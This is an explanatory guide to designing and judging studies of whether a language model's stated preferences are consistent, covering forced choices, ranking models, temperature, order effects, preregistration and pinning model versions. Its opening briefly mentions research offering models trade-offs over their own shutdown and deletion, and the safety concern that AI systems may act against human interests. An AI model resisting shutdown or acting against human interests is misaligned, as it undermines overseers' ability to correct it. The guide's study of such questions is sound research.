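# How to run and judge a study of whether an AI model's preferences are consistent

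## What a preference consistency study measures

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text piece by piece, for example to answer a user's question. Researchers now ask these models which of two things they would rather have, as economists and psychologists have long asked people. In a preference consistency study, they collect many such choices from one model, measure how far the choices agree with one another, and draw a conclusion about the model. A consistency score sums up the agreement in one number. The simplest is the share of repeated answers that match.

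People run these studies for different reasons. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (Jee and Shaw, 2026) tests whether models favour films that critics admire or films that sold tickets. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) offers models trade-offs involving their own shutdown, deletion and free time, on the reasoning that an AI system that cared about its own welfare would make such trade-offs coherently. Another reason is AI safety. The worry that AI systems will act against human interests assumes that models have consistent preferences and that these preferences influence what the models do, as *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) points out.

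The word "preference" has two meanings here. An elicited preference is the option a model picks when a researcher asks it to choose, rank or price options. A latent preference is a lasting disposition inside the model that would cause its choices, and nobody observes it directly. The study's data are all elicited preferences, so any statement about a latent preference is an inference from them.

### From single choices to a ranking

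The researcher usually gives the model a forced choice, describing two options and telling it to name one and write nothing else. Jee and Shaw asked "Which of these two films do you prefer?", gave two titles with their years as A and B, and told the model to respond with the letter only. They were this strict because developers train models to avoid open value judgements, so a looser question tends to get a hedged answer.

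The drawback of this strictness is that a model with no lean either way must still produce a letter. This may happen often. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), when 24 models could also reply that they had an equal preference or that the answer depends, they did so in 48.2 to 100 per cent of the questions that asked for a preference outright. The answer options are therefore part of the measuring instrument, together with the wording and the scoring rule.

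One forced choice concerns one pair. To get from pairs to a ranking, researchers use a fitted preference model, a statistical model that gives each option a strength and predicts choices from those strengths. Jee and Shaw used the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If option X has strength s(X) and option Y has strength s(Y), both positive numbers, then

P(X over Y) = s(X) / (s(X) + s(Y)).

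A computer searches for the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose a language model picks X over Y three times out of four, and Y over Z two times out of three. Strengths of 6 for X, 2 for Y and 1 for Z reproduce both figures. They also imply that the model will pick X over Z about 86 per cent of the time (6 out of 7), even though it has not yet been asked to choose between them.

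Researchers depend on this ability to fill gaps because the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of options. Jee and Shaw's 200 films make 19,900 pairs. They collected 4,000 comparisons in each of five runs. After a first broad pass, they used most of their queries on films of similar strength and on the upper part of the ranking, because comparing a very strong film with a very weak one adds little information. Other studies use a similar method in which each option's strength follows a bell curve around an average.

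The procedure returns a ranking whether or not the choices are consistent. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven models, among other things, which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. No single ordering of the three people fits those answers. A Bradley–Terry fit would still produce an ordering and treat the misfit as noise, so a published ranking is not by itself evidence that the choices were consistent.

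### Sampling, temperature and access through an API

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the software then draws one piece at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. A researcher who sends the same forced choice ten times may therefore get seven As and three Bs even though neither the model nor the question has changed.

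Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the software draws from them. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature and then converts them into probabilities. If a model gives A a probability of 70 per cent and B 30 per cent at temperature 1, the split is about 60 to 40 at temperature 2 and about 84 to 16 at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0 the software takes the piece with the highest score, so in principle the reply is A every time.

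Temperature can change a consistency score a good deal even when the model's lean stays the same. Two replies from the model in this example match 58 per cent of the time at temperature 1 and 100 per cent of the time at temperature 0. Jee and Shaw worked at temperature 0, whereas Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, mostly asked each question ten times at temperature 1. Repeat-agreement figures from two such designs are therefore not directly comparable.

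Researchers usually reach a commercial model through the provider's application programming interface (API), which lets one computer program send requests to another. The request contains the name of a model, the question and settings such as the temperature, and the reply comes back as text. The model runs on the provider's machines, so the researcher has to trust that the named model is the one that answered.

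A model normally can't see earlier requests unless the researcher includes them in the new one. Mikaelson and colleagues kept every request separate for this reason. A person taking a survey can remember an earlier answer and repeat it to appear consistent. A model that receives each question in a fresh request can't do this, so any agreement between its answers must come from the model itself, the layout of the question, or the settings.

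### Four claims of increasing strength

Preference consistency studies can support four claims, and much of the confusion about these studies comes from people treating evidence for one claim as evidence for another.

1. The answer claim: the model gave these answers.
2. The agreement claim: the answers agree with one another.
3. The prediction claim: the answers predict choices that played no part in the analysis.
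4. The latent-preference claim: a latent preference produces the answers.

The answer claim is modest but still needs support. For the film study, the claim is that a particular model, given a particular prompt at temperature 0, returned these 20,000 letters. It is false if the provider served a different model, or if a script misread "I'd rather not choose" as a vote for one of the options.

The agreement claim concerns response consistency, which is how far a model's answers agree across repeats, option orders, wordings or related questions. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested related questions by having models estimate what a described user would pay. Suppose the user would pay up to $200 for one hotel room and $260 for another, and both are listed at $150. The price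 of the second room should then have to rise by $60 to make the user indifferent between them. Ford and colleagues asked for the maximum prices and the price change separately, for flights, apartments and hotels. In six models, they found large gaps between the stated price change and the one implied by the maximum prices, and averaging over more repeats would not remove these gaps. They also caution that a model could pass the test and still be wrong about the user.

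For the prediction claim, researchers need held-out choices, which they exclude from all fitting and scoring and use only to test predictions. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted strengths for seven models in four subject areas and predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4 per cent. The lowest accuracy among the 28 fits was 88.9 per cent. This result is substantial because, for each model and subject, a single list of strengths stands in for a large body of choices, including some not used in the fit.

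Accurate prediction within one question format still falls short of the latent-preference claim. Zhou and Ackerman also gave the same models writing and translation tasks, and told them that if their work won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who could not see which outcome each piece was for favoured the work done for the high-ranked one 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the models were simply urged to do well, judges favoured their work 76.8 per cent of the time. The near-even split arguably counts against a preference that motivates effort more than against a latent preference of any kind, since a model disposed to choose an outcome need not write a better essay for it. But it does show that accurate prediction within one question format guarantees little outside it.

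Accurately predicting a model's choices also doesn't show what causes them. A model may pick the critics' favourites because its training text contains decades of film criticism, and Jee and Shaw set aside whether to call that a taste. Chawla and colleagues similarly use "preference" to mean only that a model behaves as if an ordering produced its choices. In their data, a mixture of several orderings often predicted held-out choices better than a single ordering did, which makes it doubtful that a model always has a single preference.

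This difficulty is familiar from research on people, where sixty years of findings show that people answer survey questions on which they hold no opinion. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies these findings to the human raters whose judgements developers use to train models. It lists the usual signs that an opinion is real: the opinion is stable over time, survives a change of wording, predicts what the person chooses, and fits with the person's related attitudes. Repeat agreement within one session is weak evidence of the first sign and no evidence of the others.

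### A model that always answers "A"

A model could reply "A" to every forced choice, whatever the options. A researcher might ask this model to choose between a week in Lisbon and a week in Oslo, ten times with Lisbon first and ten times with Oslo first.

| Option A | Option B | Ten replies | City picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | Oslo | A every time | Lisbon, 10 of 10 |
| Oslo | Lisbon | A every time | Oslo, 10 of 10 |

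Within each row the model picks the same city every time, so its repeat agreement is 100 per cent. But its choice reverses from one row to the next, and it picks each city 10 times out of 20. It would have replied the same way whatever the two options were, so the perfect repeat agreement is not evidence that it prefers either Lisbon or Oslo.

A careless layout can make a model that always answers "A" appear to have perfectly coherent preferences. Suppose the researcher has a list of 50 cities and always prints the one that comes earlier in the list as option A. The model then picks the earlier city in every pair. Its choices contain no cycles, and a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the cities exactly in list order. That ranking predicts every held-out choice correctly as long as the held-out questions follow the same layout. Asking every pair in both orders exposes the problem, because each city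 then wins exactly half of its contests and all the estimated strengths are equal.

Real models sometimes give the same letter whichever order the options appear in. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but took the money in both orders at $10,000 and the car in both orders at $1,000. They interpreted the constant "A" as the model's way of marking indifference. That is plausible for this pair, since the answers change sensibly with the sum, but a habit of favouring the first letter whenever two options are close would produce the same pattern. On either interpretation, twenty identical replies to the $3,000 question would not show which option the model favours.

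### The dispute, and three safeguards

Mazeika and colleagues report that larger models make coherent choices, while Mikaelson and colleagues found coherent trade-offs in only 5 of 48 combinations of model and outcome type, and no detectable trade-off in 26. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) showed in *Randomness, Not Representation* that the question format can strongly affect the results. GPT-4o appeared to value lives differently by country, but when they offered it a "no preference" option, it chose that option for every pair of countries. As Hung (2026) points out in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, the conflicting studies differ in their models, outcomes and instruments all at once, so comparing their published results cannot show which difference explains the conflict.

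Three safeguards make a study checkable by exposing errors that a consistency score can hide. First, researchers should identify the exact model tested. A provider can put a new release behind an old name halfway through data collection, and the switch may look like a change in the model's preferences. Second, researchers should store every complete, unedited response before anyone extracts an answer or discards anything. Otherwise, no one can tell whether a high score came from the model or from a script that discarded refusals and misread hedged answers. Third, they should run held-out tests to check whether the score describes more than the choices used to calculate it. These tests must present the options in both orders, or a model that always answers "A" will pass.

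## Fixing the claim, the questions and the analysis before collecting data

Identifying the model, storing its responses and running held-out tests do little good if researchers choose the questions or the score after seeing the answers. This is easy to do with a language model, because thousands of answers cost little and arrive within hours. A researcher who gets a disappointing score can reword the question, lower the temperature or drop some awkward pairs, and run everything again. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, treat this as a form of p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one gives the desired result. They note that rerunning the published version may not expose the p-hacking, because that version can give similar answers again.

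The usual remedy is preregistration, in which researchers write down and date their plan before they collect data. Khan and colleagues recommend it for studies of models' cultural values because the preferences models express are so unpredictable.

### What to write down before the first request

A plan for a preference study needs at least six entries. The table shows them for an imaginary study that asks one model which of two cities it would rather visit for a week. The study uses 25 cities, which make 300 pairs, and asks about each pair ten times in each order.

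| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model's choices between these cities agree across option orders, and a single ranking predicts choices left out of the fit. |
| Result that would count against it | A primary score below the pass mark, or a ranking that predicts fewer than 75 per cent of held-out choices. |
| Primary score | The share of the 240 fitted pairs in which the same city wins most of the valid replies in both orders. A tie in either order counts as a failure. |
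| Pass mark | 0.80, or 192 of the 240 pairs. |
| Exclusion rules | Any reply other than a single A or B is invalid. The script resends the question once, then records a missing answer. If more than 5 per cent of answers are missing, the researchers report that the instrument failed and give no score. |
| Held-out set | 60 pairs, drawn at random before the first request, with all their orders, wordings and repeats. |

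The claim has two parts because one can hold without the other. If the score passes but the prediction fails, the researchers can report only agreement between orders.

Researchers who plan to measure "consistency" need to specify how they will calculate the score. The same replies can be scored for repeat agreement, order agreement or the number of cycles, and researchers who left the choice open could publish whichever result looks best. Thomas and colleagues advise giving the exact quantity as a formula over valid outputs, and defining a valid output by its format and permitted labels.

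A pass mark is useful only if models without preferences score well below it. In the city study, a model that always answers "A" scores 0, and one that answers at random scores about 0.28. The pass mark of 0.80 is well above both, but there is no statistical reason to choose exactly that figure, so the main benefit of writing it down early is that nobody can change it later. Jee and Shaw also fixed their pass marks before analysis, at 0.95 for repeat agreement and 0.80 for the correlation between rankings.

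Exclusion rules matter because models sometimes refuse to answer. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) posed 18 dilemmas about values 40 times each to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and 74 of the 720 replies were refusals. A researcher could exclude those replies, count them as indifference or count them as failures, and each choice might give a different score.

The held-out set has to consist of whole pairs. If the version of a question with Lisbon first goes into the fit and the version with Oslo first goes into the test, the test partly repeats a question the fit has already used.

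### A public registry or the researchers' own repository

Researchers can submit the plan to a public registry such as AsPredicted or the Open Science Framework (OSF), which dates it, or commit it to their own repository, a folder in which the program git records every change.

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) committed a file of predictions and criteria for each part of the study to a git repository before generating any production data. The researchers' rule was to leave the file unedited even if they later found a flaw in it. They reasoned that criteria written in ordinary language are easy to reword after an inconvenient result, and that the git history would show any tampering. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) kept its own log of when each plan was frozen, and used file creation times to confirm that some predictions came before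 the scores.

Researchers control both records, which weakens them as evidence. The owner of a git repository can rewrite its history and set the date on a commit, and file creation times are just as easy to change. Only someone with an earlier copy can see the tampering. Researchers can also keep several plans in a private repository and later show only the one that worked. A registry is better evidence of the date because it comes from a third party, but the repository holds the exact prompts and scripts that a registration form only summarises. Researchers can easily combine the two. Git computes a short fingerprint from the contents of each commit, and they can paste it into the public registration. If they change a file afterwards, the fingerprint no longer matches.

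Even a public registration date doesn't rule out that the researchers had already seen some of the model's answers. They can query a released model at any time, whereas the data in a survey of people don't exist until the survey goes out. The OSF registration for *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), dated 9 May 2026, includes a foreknowledge statement in which the researchers disclose that they already knew one model's accuracy on two benchmarks.

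Thomas and colleagues propose that researchers register the plan with a list of eligible future models, then run it on the first one released. They tried this on two tasks where any positive finding had to be false: detecting AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020, and judging which of two days' food had fewer calories. When a set-up produced a false finding on one model, it failed to do so on the next eligible model in 73.9 per cent of cases on the review task and 72.7 per cent on the calorie task. Some of those false findings were probably luck and would have vanished anyway, since a result of 53 per cent on 100 calorie comparisons counted as a finding, although statistical significance would have needed 59 per cent.

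The proposal suits claims about language models in general better than claims about one model, because a successor may really have different preferences. For a claim about one model, the best available approach is to pilot the questions on options that the main study won't use and to list every pilot run in the registration.

### Asking every question in both orders

The question format, like the score, needs to be fixed before data collection. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which prompt formatting alone shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. In forced choices, the order of the options is usually the most damaging format effect. Asking each question in both orders doubles the number of requests but reveals choices that depend on an option's position.

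Repeating a question in one order won't expose order effects. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) replayed 493 identical comparisons and got the same winner 98.6 per cent of the time, but swapping the two options changed the winner in 8.8 per cent of pairs in one study and 8.5 per cent in another. The model favoured the second option in one of these studies and showed almost no preference for either position in the other, so a correction estimated on one set of questions may be wrong for another. The effect on the ranking was small, and scores from the two orders had a correlation of 0.982.

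Other models do much worse. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) covers 27 runs in which models chose between texts. The order of the texts decided the choice for 8 to 84 per cent of the items, depending on the run, with a median of 40 per cent. GPT-3.5 picked the first text 11 per cent of the time in one run and 49 per cent when the same comparison was run again on the same day. According to *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), position bias mainly affects choices between options that are close in value, which are the pairs a researcher most needs for ranking neighbouring options.

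The most detailed order check comes from Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*. They offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. Each model received 960 prompts, covering every combination of ten time horizons (nine deadlines and no deadline), three larger sums, eight scenarios, two label styles and two option orders. The next table shows how often four models chose the ten-year option when the prompt gave no deadline.

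| Model | Six-month option first | Ten-year option first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% | 88% |

Haiku took whichever option came second in 77 per cent of the pairs, and chose the ten-year option both times in the other 23 per cent. On its own, its average of 62 per cent for the ten-year option would look like a mild preference for waiting. Opus chose the ten-year option in nearly every prompt, whatever the order.

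A model can also pass the order check in one condition and fail it in another. When the prompt set no deadline, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model, chose the same option in both orders for 92 per cent of the pairs. When the prompt set a deadline of one, two or five years, the figures were 6, 0 and 6 per cent. Random answering can't explain figures this low, because two random replies to the same question match at least half the time on average. The model was mostly picking the option that came first. Researchers should check order in every condition they intend to report, not only in a pilot.

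Jee and Shaw instead randomised the order on each request, which adds no requests and, on average, cancels a constant lean towards one position. But if a pair comes up only once, you can't tell whether order decided the choice.

### Reporting order effects before averaging

Asking in both orders doesn't help if the researchers then publish only the average. Won and colleagues demonstrate this with a common score for how firmly a model takes sides. If P is the share of replies that favour one side of a dilemma, counted over both orders, the score for that dilemma is

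2 × |P − 0.5|,

which is 1 when every reply favours the same side and 0 when the replies split evenly. They then average it over all dilemmas.

On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" in all 20 replies with the options in one order, and in all 20 with the order swapped. Each side therefore received 20 of the 40 answers, so P is 0.5 and the score is 0. A model that found the two sides equally good would get the same score. Anyone who read only the average would report indifference, but the model gave the same letter every time, so its replies are not evidence of how it rates either side.

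Which letters the model picks shows which of the two cases applies. Won and colleagues call a dilemma position-locked if the same letter wins a majority in both orders. This can happen by chance. If an indifferent model gives 20 replies in each order, each letter has a 41 per cent chance of a majority, and there is an 18 per cent chance of a tie. The same letter then wins in both orders with a probability of 2 × 0.41², or about 34 per cent, so an indifferent model should lock on about six dilemmas out of 18. DeepSeek-V4-Flash locked on all 18. Opus locked on 11, which would rarely happen by chance (p ≈ 0.017), while Claude Sonnet 5 locked on nine, which easily could (p ≈ 0.12).

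The locked dilemmas lowered Opus's average to 0.34. It scored 0.62 on the seven dilemmas where its letter changed with the content and 0.17 on the 11 locked ones. Won and colleagues warn that the 0.62 can't simply replace the average, because it describes only the dilemmas that Opus answered by content. Researchers should commit in their plan to reporting the result for each order, and the share of locked questions, before any combined score. They should also set a limit for that share, above which they won't interpret a low score.

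### Labels, wordings and a way to express no preference

If option A always comes first, swapping the options can't separate a habit of answering "A" from a habit of picking whatever comes first. Changing the labels, for instance by printing option B above option A, can separate the two. Repeating every question with a second set of labels doubles the number of requests again, but randomising the labels adds none. Chawla and colleagues gave their options randomised identifiers and also used both orders and several rewordings of each question. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues replaced "a" and "b" with "x" and "y", most models barely changed their answers where the deadline matched one of the payment dates. Several model families were less stable at deadlines between those dates, where order effects were also largest.

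Asking the questions in several wordings can reveal a result that depends on one phrase. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, one coefficient of the choice model fitted to Qwen 3 (8B) was 0.31 under the baseline prompt and 0.19 under a version in neutral sentences, although the fit was good both times (R² of 0.89 and 0.92). A good fit under one wording therefore doesn't guarantee the same estimate under another.

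Each extra wording requires another round of requests and may also change the question, so researchers should say in advance which wordings ought to agree. Jee and Shaw expected "prefer", "like more" and "closer to your taste" to get the same answers, but did not expect this of a fourth question about what to recommend to a general audience.

Khan and colleagues measured how much models' answers shift when only the format changes. They asked five models 180 survey questions at temperature 0 and averaged three runs. They reversed the answer list, so that "very important" came first or last, and asked for either the number of an answer or its full text. The average answers of people in 15 countries had a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the format changes frequently shifted the models' answers by more than that. A study that compares models with countries could therefore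 reach a different conclusion depending on the answer format it uses.

In a second experiment, models judged 600 pairs of job application letters, with the letters in each pair rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. The table gives the smallest and largest effects across six cultural dimensions.

| What changed | Smallest effect | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|
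| Comparing two letters or rating each separately | 0.025 | 0.168 |
| A scale of four, five or six points | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| Judging as hiring manager, applicant or career coach | 0.064 | 0.367 |
| Giving reasons before the rating or not | 0.015 | 0.770 |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because Khan and colleagues used a different formula when a change had three versions. Not every shift is an error, either. A hiring manager and an applicant may reasonably value different things, and a model that writes out its reasons has more to base its rating on. A shift after reversing the answer list is clearer evidence of a fault, because the question and the possible answers stay the same.

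Offering a model the option to express no preference helps show which choices it made only because it had to. GPT-4o's ranking of lives by country, for example, vanished once Khan and colleagues offered a neutral answer. But the option can also hide a preference, because a model trained to avoid value judgements may choose the neutral answer even when it leans one way. It is safer to run the neutral option as a separate condition alongside the forced choice, and to report both.

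### How many repeats

Suppose the model picks Lisbon over Oslo in 9 of 10 replies. The observed agreement is 0.90, but ten replies pin down the underlying rate only loosely. The Wilson interval is a standard way to put a range around a proportion. With p for the observed proportion, n for the number of replies and z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

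For p = 0.9 and n = 10, this gives a range of about 0.60 to 0.98, so the model might pick Lisbon anywhere from three times in five to almost every time. More repeats narrow the range slowly.

| Replies for Lisbon | Observed share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.60 to 0.98 |
| 36 of 40 | 0.90 | 0.77 to 0.96 |
| 90 of 100 | 0.90 | 0.83 to 0.94 |
| 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.72 to 1.00 |

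Ten identical replies are compatible with an underlying rate as low as 0.72. A researcher would need 73 identical replies in a row to raise the lower limit to 0.95 for a single pair.

Measuring an average over many pairs takes far fewer repeats of each pair than measuring the choice on a single pair. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, tested six models on questions about compass directions and asked how many repeats would make the average score predictable to within a band of 0.01. At default settings, GPT-4o needed 21 repeats of a test with 100 questions but only three of a test with 5,760. These questions have right answers, so the exact numbers may not carry over to preferences, but chance variation partly cancels across pairs just as it does across questions. A study of a model's choices overall should therefore use its requests on more pairs,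 while a claim about a particular pair, such as Lisbon and Oslo, needs many repeats of that pair.

The Wilson interval also assumes that the replies are independent and that the underlying rate stays fixed. The two GPT-3.5 runs that differed so much within a day suggest that these assumptions may not hold. Spreading the repeats over several sessions takes longer but can reveal such shifts.

### Temperature 0 or the default

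Testing at temperature 0 exposes instability that doesn't come from deliberate random sampling, and it requires few repeats. Blackwell and colleagues rarely needed more than three to reach their band when they used temperature 0 and a fixed seed (the number that starts the random draws). However, only the model they ran on their own computer always gave identical results once they had fixed the seed.

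Running the model at temperature 0 hides how strongly it leans towards an answer. A model that gives Lisbon a probability of 51 per cent and a model that gives it 99 per cent will both answer "Lisbon" every time. Ten identical replies at temperature 0 are also not ten independent pieces of evidence, so the Wilson interval doesn't apply to them. Running the model at its default temperature shows how strong the lean is and is often closer to what ordinary users get, but it needs many more repeats.

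The choice of sampling settings can shift the average score as well as its spread. On the larger compass test, GPT-3.5 Turbo's average rose from 0.55 at default settings to 0.59 at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. The plan should therefore name one setting for the primary score and treat the other as a check. Won and colleagues note that some models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, have no temperature setting.

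### Paying for the controls

Testing every combination of two orders, two sets of labels, three wordings, and versions with and without a neutral option, ten times each, takes 72,000 requests for the 300 pairs of cities. Researchers can instead ask all 300 pairs in both orders ten times, which takes 6,000 requests. They can then pick 60 pairs at random and ask them again in both orders, ten times each, under four changes made one at a time: the new labels, each of the two extra wordings, and the neutral option. That adds 4,800 requests, for a total of 10,800. Because this smaller design never combines the new labels with an extra wording, it can't detect a labelling habit that appears only under one of those wordings.

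## Pinning the model, the provider and the settings

Researchers can pool the 10,800 replies in the city study only if the same model gave all of them, which a shared model name doesn't guarantee. Each reply depends on the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training produced), the software and hardware that run them, and everything the request contains besides the question. If any of these changes partway through the study, the consistency score combines answers from two systems.

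Even published work often can't be rerun. Baltes and colleagues cite a check of 18 software engineering papers that used OpenAI models and shared their materials. Only five had materials complete enough to run, and none of those five reruns fully reproduced the original results.

### Snapshots and aliases

A provider may offer the same model under two kinds of name. The name `gpt-4o` is an alias, which OpenAI can redirect to a newer release. The name `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` refers to a snapshot, a release that the provider says it will not change. The two names differ by only a few characters, so it is easy to use the alias without thinking. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues, 2025) reports that 72 of 200 open-source programs that call language models used a name without a fixed version.

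A provider may call a model name a "snapshot" even when the model behind it can change. An entry for 24 June 2026 in OpenAI's *Changelog* announces an update to the "`chat-latest` snapshot", which points to whichever Instant model ChatGPT is currently using. In this report's terms `chat-latest` is an alias, and a study that used it throughout June probably tested two models. A date in the name is a better sign of a fixed model than the word "snapshot", but some models have had no dated name. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, researchers asked for a dated version of a GPT-5 chat model because the name they had to use could switch to a different model.

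Pinning a snapshot stops the provider from redirecting a study to another release, but OpenAI doesn't promise that a pinned model will give identical replies. According to a copy of OpenAI's API reference hosted by Apidog, developers should expect behaviour to differ between snapshots, and OpenAI doesn't count these differences as breaking changes. It recommends that developers use pinned versions and also run their own tests.

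Researchers should request the snapshot by its full name and save the model name returned with each reply. If they can only use an alias, they should treat the dates of data collection as part of the model's name.

### Hosts and gateways

An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. Several companies may host the same model, and a gateway such as OpenRouter forwards each request to one of them. Two requests for the same model can therefore reach different machines running different software.

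Hosts may also store the weights at different precisions. Developers often publish weights with 16 bits per number, and a host can save memory by rounding them to 8 or 4 bits, a process called quantisation. The rounding slightly shifts the probability of every reply. This usually won't overturn a strong preference for Lisbon, but it may change which city the model favours when Lisbon and Oslo are nearly tied.

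The best evidence on how often hosted models change comes from Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They monitored 189 endpoints (each is one model as served by one host) every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. The table shows the hosts with more than ten endpoints.

| Host | Endpoints | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
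|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 18 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 71 | 11 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 14 | 1 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 0 | 0.0 |

Across all ten hosts, the rate was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If changes occur at random at that rate, the chance of at least one is about 6 per cent during a four-week study and about 35 per cent between two waves six months apart. No changes were observed at OpenAI, which is encouraging, but with only 6.9 endpoint-years of observation, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 a year.

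A dated model name offers less protection against unannounced changes when another company hosts the model. Chauvin and colleagues flagged three changes within six months in Fireworks' version of `deepseek-chat-v3-0324`, although the name refers to a single published release. On another host, Crusoe, the most probable first word of DeepSeek-R1's reply changed. In a forced choice at temperature 0, a change like this would reverse the answer.

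The gateway can also impose its own rules. From 24 September 2025, requests for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter had to set an output limit of at least 16 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), while OpenAI's own API still accepted a limit of one. Researchers who use a gateway should fix the host, turn off automatic switching between hosts, and record which host answered each request.

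### The settings to record

Baltes and colleagues require a paper to state the exact model version, the dates and every parameter the researchers set. They also recommend listing the defaults, because providers can change them. The table applies these guidelines to a preference study.

| What to fix | Model behind an API | Open-weight model on the researchers' own computer |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Snapshot requested, and name returned with each reply | Source, version and hash of every weight file |
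| Place | Host, and gateway route if any | Type and number of GPUs (the processors that run the model) |
| Software | Backend fingerprint, if the host returns one | Inference program and its version, batch size |
| Precision | As the host states it, or "not disclosed" | Bits per weight and quantisation method |
| Instructions | Full system prompt, or "none" | The same, plus the chat template |
| Reasoning | Effort level, or "off" | The same |
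| Sampling | Temperature, top-p and seed | The same |
| Limits | Maximum output tokens, timeout, number of retries | The same |
| Time | Date and time of every request | The same |

The system prompt is a standing instruction that the model reads before the question. Changing it can change the model's behaviour even when the weights stay the same. In 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt three times. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the changes and a faulty update for the third. A chat app is a poor place to run a study because its system prompt can change in this way. Through an API, researchers can set their own system prompt, although the provider may still add hidden instructions.

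The reasoning setting controls how much reasoning a model writes out before it answers. *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026) lists leaving it unset as a poor coding practice. The setting determines whether a preference study measures a model's immediate choice or its choice after deliberation, so researchers should always set it explicitly. Top-p restricts sampling to the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p, so a top-p of 1 excludes no tokens.

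A token limit or timeout that is too low can make a working model look broken. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) sent one prompt to 11 models, first with a limit of 1,500 tokens and then with 8,000. Eight returned invalid output at the lower limit and valid output at the higher one. One of those eight took 77.7 seconds to reply, but Sarkar's software normally gave up after 60 seconds and logged a connection failure. Sarkar had earlier concluded that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu were inaccessible, but withdrew that finding because the timeout was the most likely explanation.

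The same mistake is easy to make in a preference study, where the answer is one letter and a limit of five tokens seems like enough. A model that reasons first could use all five before giving the letter.

For open weights, the most important entry is the hash of each weight file, which changes if any weight differs. Baltes and colleagues give the example of Llama 3.3 in the program Ollama, with the tag `70b-instruct-q8_0` and the checksum `d5b5e1b84868`. The tag identifies the 70-billion-parameter version with 8-bit weights, and the checksum lets another team confirm that it has the same files. That team also needs the chat template, which adds the markers that separate the system prompt, the question and the reply, because different markers change the model's input.

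### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical replies

Temperature 0 removes the random draw, but the scores the software compares still vary slightly between requests. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can affect the last digits. In a common number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6.

A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. When the batch size changes, the software may add the same numbers in a different order. Chauvin and colleagues cite work by Thinking Machines Lab that identifies this as the reason replies vary even on one GPU. Successive requests may also go to different GPUs, which adds variation.

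These rounding errors are tiny, so they matter only when two options have almost the same score. An error can reverse the answer if A's score is 0.0001 above B's, but not if it is 2 above. Disagreement between one-letter replies at temperature 0 should therefore come mainly from pairs with nearly equal scores. Reasoning models are more vulnerable, because a rounding error can change one word early in the working, and everything after it builds on that word. Baltes and colleagues add that the problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, because a small difference can change which sub-networks are used.

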